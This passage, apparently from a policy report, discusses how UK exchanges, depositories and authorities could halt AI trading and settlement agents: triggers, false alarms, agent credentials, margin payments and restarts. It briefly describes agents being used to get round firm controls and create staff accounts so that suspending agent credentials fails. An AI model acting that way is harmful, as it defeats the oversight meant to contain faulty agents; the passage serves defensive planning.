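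#### Who would trigger the stop

In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, the agents sent all their orders within about four minutes of the first fall in price. Officials at two authorities could take that long to find the right people to call. A stop meant to prevent a crash would therefore have to start automatically, and the exchange is the natural place for it because prices form there. Officials could still order a slower stop, for example after several banks reported the same faulty update.

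Settlement has no market price that could trigger a stop, so a depository could instead look for a sudden rise in the number of instructions that banks cancel and replace. But a false alarm would stop every agent in the market. Suppose the depository's software checks once a minute during a ten-hour day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time. In a year of 250 business days it would make 150,000 checks, which means about three false alarms every two years. The depository could make the alarm less sensitive, but then the software would take longer to detect a real fault.

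A model's supplier could also stop its customers' agents by withdrawing the model. It may be the first to know that an update is faulty, but it doesn't know which payments its customers owe that morning, and withdrawing the model could shut down much else that they use it for. It would do better to warn the banks and the authorities and let them choose what to stop.

National borders limit all of these stops. If a company's shares traded in both London and New York and the UK blocked agents from trading them in London, agents could still sell them in New York.

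#### How to recognise an agent

Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, notes that agents can run across several cloud services and countries, so there is often no single physical off-switch. The title suggests looking for one in financial infrastructure instead. Wherever an agent's software runs, it can trade only through a broker or an exchange, and can settle only through a firm with access to a depository.

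These firms would first have to know which orders and instructions come from agents, and existing order records don't show this reliably. A new label would help, but it is hard to decide whether it should cover orders that an agent proposes and a trader approves. If the stop applied to these orders, it could halt much of a trading desk's ordinary work, but if they were exempt, a firm could keep its agent trading through the stop by having someone approve each order.

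A simpler solution is possible in settlement. A depository could give each bank one set of credentials for its staff and another for its agents, and suspend only the agents' set, so that staff could go on delivering securities. If the agents' credentials were also tied to specific versions of the agent, the depository could suspend only the agents running a faulty update. The Financial Stability Board's draft already suggested individual identifiers for agents and access rights that can change from moment to moment.

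Suspending an agent's credentials would not stop it if it used a person's login. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, in which UK authorities and firms plan for disruption, added a similar danger to its library of test scenarios in 2026. In the scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get round a firm's controls, create staff accounts and use those accounts to carry out unauthorised transactions. A depository that suspended only the agents' credentials would leave the staff accounts working.

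#### What happens to payments already due

Stopping agents doesn't cancel what their firms owe. The table shows the effect of a stop that blocks new messages from agents but leaves staff free to act.

| When the stop begins | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the instruction | Staff have to send it, or the delivery will be late |
| The instruction is on hold | It stays on hold until staff release it |
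| The instruction is released and matched | It still settles, unless somebody puts it back on hold |
| The transfer is final | Nothing changes |
| The clearing house has called for margin | The firm still has to pay by the deadline |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous. At least once a day, many clearing houses collect cash from members whose positions have lost value and pass it to members whose positions have gained. Suppose the losing members owe £500 million by 10:00, and a stop at 09:30 prevents four of them from sending £150 million of this. The clearing house still owes the full £500 million to the members whose positions gained. It can cover the shortfall with its own cash and credit lines, or pay late, which may cause a member that was counting on the money to miss a payment of its own. It may also have to decide whether to declare the four members in default, even though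 they are solvent. The sums are largest after a sharp move in prices, when an authority would be most likely to order a stop.

The stop should therefore let some payments through. Ordinary code could allow a payment if it goes to the clearing house, equals the amount called and comes from the firm's own account. Even a faulty agent could do little harm with such a payment, since the firm owes the money anyway. The third condition would also prevent an agent from paying with clients' assets.

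Deliveries of securities are harder to exempt, because the depository can't tell whether a client meant to sell 1,000 shares or 10,000. But blocking one delivery can make others fail too, as when firm A owes shares to B, B owes the same shares to C, and C owes them to D. To keep firms from rushing to bypass the stop, authorities would probably have to waive the penalties for late delivery, as ASX did after its failure in 2024.

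The Bank is also considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for core systems, which would allow one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This might help firms that can't work without their agents. If a clearing member's agent stopped, another bank could send the member's margin payments. In a market-wide stop, though, the other bank's agents would have stopped too, so the arrangement would work only if that bank could send the payments with conventional software or experienced staff, and had rehearsed doing so for another firm.

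The restart needs planning as well. If every agent restarts at once, each will face an hour's backlog, and they may all try to borrow the same shares or hold back cash until others have paid. Authorities could restart a few firms at a time, beginning with those that owe payments and deliveries to the most other firms. They would also need to know that somebody had fixed the fault, which took two days at ASX.
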